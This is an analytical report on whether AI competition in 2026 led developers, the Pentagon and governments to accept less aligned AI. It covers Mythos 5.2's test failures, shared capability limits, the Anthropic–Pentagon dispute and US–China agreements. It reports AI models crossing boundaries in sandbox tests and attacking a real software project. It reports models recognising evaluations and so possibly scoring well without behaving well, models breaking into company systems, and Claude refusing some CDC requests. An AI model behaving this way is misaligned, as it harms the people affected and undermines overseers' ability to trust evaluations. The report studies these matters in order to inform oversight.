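These figures show a large improvement during a close race, so competition did not stop Anthropic from improving its models' behaviour. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 knowing that it still crossed the boundary in about one scenario in 32. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an August assessment that covers Mythos 5, had argued that the expected harm from misalignment the company knew about was low. That may be correct, since real sandboxes should be stronger than the weakened ones in the test.

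To tell whether rivalry led Anthropic to accept the fault, we would need to know at what failure rate Anthropic would have held the model back, and whether it set that limit before seeing the result. It would also help to know how much another month of work would have lowered the rate, and whether anyone proposed delaying the release by a month.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. To see how much this could matter, suppose the model never crosses the boundary when it suspects a test. The table shows how often it would have to fail in the remaining scenarios to produce an overall failure rate of 3.1%.

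| Share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test | Failure rate when it does not |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 96% | 78% |

The last row is a worst case rather than an estimate, because the 96% comes from a different test and a model can consider that it might be in an evaluation without believing it or changing what it does. But the table shows why a good score becomes less informative as suspicion grows. At 50% suspicion, a result of 3.1% still rules out a very badly behaved model, while at 96% it rules out almost nothing.

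Other evidence suggests that a model's suspicion of being tested may matter less than this. When the Institute replayed a scenario in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. If believing the situation was real made little difference to Mythos 5, its 39% figure may be fairly accurate. The same may not be true of its successor. Researchers could check by making the scenarios realistic enough that the successor rarely mentions a test, then seeing whether its failure rate rises.

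Competition could make this problem worse even if no company intended it. Developers want good scores to show customers and regulators, and a model that has learned to recognise tests will produce them. An honest developer and a careless one could therefore publish the same score of 3.1%.

### Proposals for a common limit

In November OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how far to let their models advance, as measured by perplexity. It took this measure from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, before it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record on this measure,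 although he acknowledged that doing so would show competitors more clearly how far OpenAI had progressed.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented the wider plan on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each one. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the two as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

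Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's figures in return. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says he is eager to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in this one. He says it misses much of what makes a model capable, because models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems in a later stage of training, reinforcement learning. He adds that the measure is easy to manipulate, and that a limit on it would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

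Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how large that gap could be, using models with public weights. Models with the same perplexity became more capable over time, at about half the speed of the best open models overall. If the leading companies' models behaved similarly, a strict limit on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, particularly if a limit pushed companies to look harder for other ways to improve their models.

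Publishing the figures had disadvantages for both companies, so the figures are better evidence that they wanted to cooperate than the essays alone. But the companies could also have had other motives. They were under pressure from lawmakers and some of their own researchers, and a shared limit could keep the leading companies from being overtaken while they worked on safety. Each company also has a reason to prefer whichever measure restricts it least.

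Someone would also need to check that companies kept to a limit. A company can keep a finished model unreleased for months, so its rivals might learn too late that it had exceeded the limit. The race models suggest that such delays make firms go too far. Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees. Such evaluators could confirm that a model was within a limit without revealing exactly how good it was.

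## What governments and militaries have done

In an AI strategy memorandum dated 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told the Pentagon to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). If he meant the alignment of AI systems, this is an unusually explicit case of tolerating less aligned systems, because he accepted imperfect alignment and gave competition as the reason.

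### What Hegseth meant by alignment

Hegseth seems more likely to have meant "alignment" in its technical sense, though this isn't certain. The word usually has that meaning in a 2026 paper on AI, and few people would weigh poor coordination between offices against losing an arms race. But he doesn't define the word and uses it only once. He also writes "aligned" and "aligns" once each, both times about whether one policy fits another. The sentence comes from a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", which is about how fast the department adopts AI, not how its models behave, so he could have been telling offices to go ahead before they all agreed.

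In the strategy, Hegseth tells officials to approach trade-offs over risk "as if we were at war". He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with contracting, hiring and the security approvals that software needs to run on military networks. He orders Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Many of the department's safety rules are internal policy rather than statute, including its directive on autonomous weapons.

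Many waivers would not involve tolerating less aligned AI. Waiving a hiring rule makes no AI system less safe, and dropping a duplicate security review may not either. Officials would be tolerating a fault if the board waived a test they expected a targeting system to fail, but they would be careless rather than tolerant if they had no idea how the system would do.

Hegseth also wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) cites an unnamed official who said the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini in four days. If testers take two months on average to find a particular danger, as in the earlier example, they have a 39% chance of finding it within 30 days and a 6% chance within four days. The real odds may be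 better, because developers test their models before release and the Pentagon may see some of them early.

Progress reports under the strategy rank many of the department's AI projects "by speed and impact". Officials will have to explain slow projects every month but may never have to explain skipping a useful test.

Hegseth's stated reason for all this is rivalry. He expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future" and wants updates to come faster than an enemy can adapt. But he also complains about old bureaucracy and "ideological 'tuning'" of AI models, and he might have wanted to get rid of both even if there were no rival.

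### Two uses that Anthropic refused

The strategy also requires the department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days. This is an example of weak constraint, because it stops suppliers from forbidding uses that the law allows. The Pentagon and Anthropic had already been arguing about such terms for months when the strategy was released.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon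 gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most but kept those two.

Anthropic had different reasons for objecting to Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare and in surveillance of Americans. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Better technology could resolve that objection. On surveillance, Anthropic mainly argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing laws, a problem that a more reliable model would make worse.

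Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created with foreign saboteurs in mind, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treats the company as a danger to national security, while the second treats it as essential.

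Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" for OpenAI's models, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

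Hegseth's remark about other suppliers shows how competition between companies can weaken a limit. If every leading developer had refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, compel a company to drop them or build its own model. Because other companies agreed to the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic's refusal lost it business and denied the Pentagon only Anthropic's own model. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic, filed in a personal capacity by employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google.

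### The Pentagon's reasons

A government has a good argument for refusing a supplier's limits. Congress, the courts and military lawyers already decide what the armed forces may do, and voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Amodei replied publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

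Michael set out the case for the designation in a four-page memo on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations. He later explained that the company's leaders had said in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. An officer in a battle would understandably find that unacceptable.

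An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the questioning raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

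The evidence did not support the fear that Anthropic could sabotage Claude remotely. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and cannot see what military users ask it. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael was still negotiating with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close here".

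The Pentagon's argument is stronger when applied to future models. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and a company that objects to autonomous weapons might train the next one to refuse to help with them. The Pentagon could keep the old version, but that version would soon be outdated. The Pentagon evaluates each new Claude model before approving it for operations, but evaluators could miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual circumstances.

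### Limits on use, not a model that disobeys

Each side had two worries, and they involve different faults.

| Worry | Who raised it | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Claude would make deadly mistakes in an autonomous weapon | Anthropic | Unreliable system |
| The government would use Claude to watch Americans on a huge scale | Anthropic | Too few limits on use |
| Claude would refuse or stop during an operation | Pentagon | Too many limits on use |
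| Anthropic would tamper with Claude | Pentagon | Disloyal supplier |

Neither side claimed that Claude had pursued goals of its own in military work. The nearest thing to disobedience in the court record came in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. Anthropic said that, apart from the argument over usage limits, government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance.

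The two disputed limits were also purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so the Pentagon could have had them removed without anyone retraining Claude. Military users would then have had fewer restrictions, while Claude would have been as aligned as before.

The first row of the table does involve reliability. The Pentagon wanted the right to use a system for a purpose its maker considered unsafe, but nothing in the court record shows that it planned to put Claude in charge of a weapon. A buyer may reject a limit on principle and still decide, after its own tests, that the maker was right.

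It is much harder to show that rivalry caused the Pentagon's demand. China was already a rival in 2024 and 2025, when the department accepted the same limits and saw no security risk in them. The main change between July 2025 and January 2026 was in the department's policy, though its leaders may also have come to see the race as closer. Competition with China also explains the demand for unrestricted weapons better than the demand for unrestricted surveillance of Americans. Even a government with no enemies could object to a supplier telling it what to do.

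### Replacements and exceptions

In early March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By late summer it had rival models on its portal and was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October.

In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their software for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing all their business with the Pentagon. Within a month, the contractors learned that they could disregard the instruction for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*.

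The National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, never stopped using Anthropic's models. It used Mythos, then the company's strongest model for hacking, to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems, and was testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left government said giving up Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

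Here rivalry had the opposite effect from the one Hegseth's strategy would suggest. The government had less restricted models from other suppliers, but it kept one from a company it had blacklisted for imposing limits, because that model was better at hacking. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, so the agency lost nothing it wanted by accepting them. A buyer loses little by accepting a limit it never planned to cross, and fear of a foreign rival can make the buyer more willing to accept it if the model is good enough.

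### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this description. She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had not given Anthropic a proper chance to respond. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers.

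The second law is broader. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under that law, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems. The majority held that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever their motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch, but the judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

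Katsas had also said at the hearing in May that the model might not work as the government wanted and was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a reason for caution with any AI model, including those that replaced Claude. Such caution is hard to reconcile with a strategy that would put the newest models into use within 30 days.

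Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If she is right, any AI company that refuses a lawful use now risks that designation as well as the loss of the contract, so fewer will refuse, and those that do will find it harder to persuade others to join them.

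The two courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought it wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals court thought it was responding to the refusal of a contract term. Neither thought the government was responding to a model that disobeyed. War did influence an earlier decision, on 8 April, when the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of managing the military's access to AI "during an active military conflict". War can therefore weaken outside checks on a military even when it doesn't change what the military wants.

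Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

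Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Its share sale later in the year still succeeded, so a leading company can apparently survive this kind of punishment, though a smaller one with mostly military customers might not.

### New checks in Washington and Beijing

Governments also added precautions in 2026, even while they competed. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that the White House was working with developers on secret safety measures after AI models broke into real companies' systems during tests that summer. Lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". In August, officials told OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers that the government would soon review new models for their potential to help make biological weapons or break into classified systems and the networks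 that control nuclear weapons.

The American government added this review even though its officials believed the country's lead over China was only about six months, so speed was not its only concern. But the review mostly covers what people could do with a model, while the incidents that summer involved models that went beyond what people had asked of them. It also exempts models whose code users can customise, including many Chinese ones. An executive at a company that officials had briefed said this exemption made no sense, because such models can be just as dangerous. If the review causes long delays, it will burden American companies that keep their models private but not some of their foreign competitors.

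The administration still cited rivalry with China. When more than 1,300 AI workers called for the country to slow down, some officials replied, "What about China?"

Chinese officials were increasingly open about their fears of AI. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency promised faster legislation on AI and safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control. It also raised the possibility that rapidly self-improving AI could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, knew of no stronger language about this danger in such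 an authoritative Chinese publication.

This evidence counts against the assumption that China's leaders would ignore a loss of control to win. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if they were ahead, because the country behind gains more from a joint slowdown. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, thinks Beijing is more interested in limits on AI than in limits on nuclear weapons because it sees an American advantage in AI. The planned standards will be better evidence once they exist. If they apply to the army and delay systems it wants, China will have put safety ahead of getting those systems sooner. Standards that cover only chatbots and other civilian products would show little about military competition.

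### What Trump and Xi put in writing

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. The September talks produced modest written agreements to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of outcomes, includes both agreements. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, confirms that both sides announced the incident channel in statements.

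The channel for reporting accidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for an attack by the American government, and a quick message could help correct them. But the channel doesn't limit what either country builds, or let one check whether the other has stopped.

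The November talks produced a broader promise with less to support it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the agreement in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and neither country should launch a major operation without a human involved.

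These are very different commitments. A general who orders an offensive and sends 500 drones that choose their own targets would break the first rule, since nobody decides on each attack, but would satisfy the last one. An officer who spends 20 seconds approving each name on a computer's list might satisfy all three.

China's account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but presents this as Xi's statement rather than an agreement between the two men. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

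| Commitment | Where it appears | What each country must do |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Written list of outcomes, September | Hold talks |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both countries' written statements, September | Set up the channel |
| AI always under human control | Xi's remarks in November, as reported by Xinhua | Not specified |
| Humans involved in military AI decisions | Bessent's interview, November | Unclear, because he described it in three ways |
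| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, November | Not specified |

The agreement that Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Two years earlier, the White House had put a narrower commitment in writing, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

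Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement, and in the same interview said that American companies had to keep their lead. Trump also opposed stronger rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the contrast between Trump and Xi at the November summit.

Bessent's account also helps explain the quarrel with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon refused to let Anthropic forbid the use of its model in lethal autonomous warfare. In November Bessent presented a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions as a major achievement. The two limits differ, but they overlap enough to suggest that the administration objected less to the limit itself than to a company setting it. A promise from China also has the advantage of restraining the other side, which a supplier's terms cannot do.

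### What Americans would trade for speed

Most Americans seem to prefer safety to speed in AI when asked to choose. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on competition with China, asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. About 80% said it should, while 9% wanted development to go as fast as possible with fewer rules.

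That choice did not mention China. Horowitz's experiment on autonomous weapons suggests that mentioning a rival could lower support for caution. In a better survey, a random half of participants would read that a three-month safety delay would cut America's lead over China from six months to three, and the rest would read only about the delay. With about 300 people in each group, the survey would usually detect a fall in support from 80% to 70%. It should also include separate questions about systems that might disobey American soldiers and systems that might harm foreign civilians, since people may accept one risk much more readily than the other.

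### Records that would show a lower bar

The Barrier Removal Board's records would be the most useful. For each waiver, they could show which requirement the board set aside, what tests had already found, who asked for the waiver and whether that person cited a foreign system. A waiver that expired when the department learned that the foreign system didn't work would be particularly good evidence that rivalry had prompted it.

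Test thresholds from before and after January 2026 would also help, if the Pentagon released them. Suppose it let a targeting aid misidentify 1% of objects in tests before the strategy and 3% afterwards. Suppose it also raised the error limit for software that books appointments at military clinics from 1% of bookings to 2%. China has little to do with clinic appointments, so a general impatience with rules would probably explain about half of the change for the targeting aid, and rivalry might explain the rest. It would also matter who the targeting errors endangered, because a higher limit for mistaking a civilian's car for a tank shows something different from a higher limit for mistaking an American tank for an enemy one.

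The Pentagon could also release the test results for the models that replaced Claude. If those models made more mistakes than Claude on the same tasks, and officials knew this when they switched, the department accepted less reliable systems to get fewer restrictions. The immediate cause would then be the dispute with Anthropic, more than competition with China. Records of the Air Force's reversal and the National Security Agency's exemption could show whether officials kept Claude because they feared falling behind China or because it was difficult to replace.

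What outsiders know about the Pentagon's reasons comes largely from Anthropic's lawsuit, which forced the government to produce Michael's memo and months of private emails. A Chinese developer is unlikely to sue the People's Liberation Army over terms of use, so comparable evidence about China will be much harder to get.
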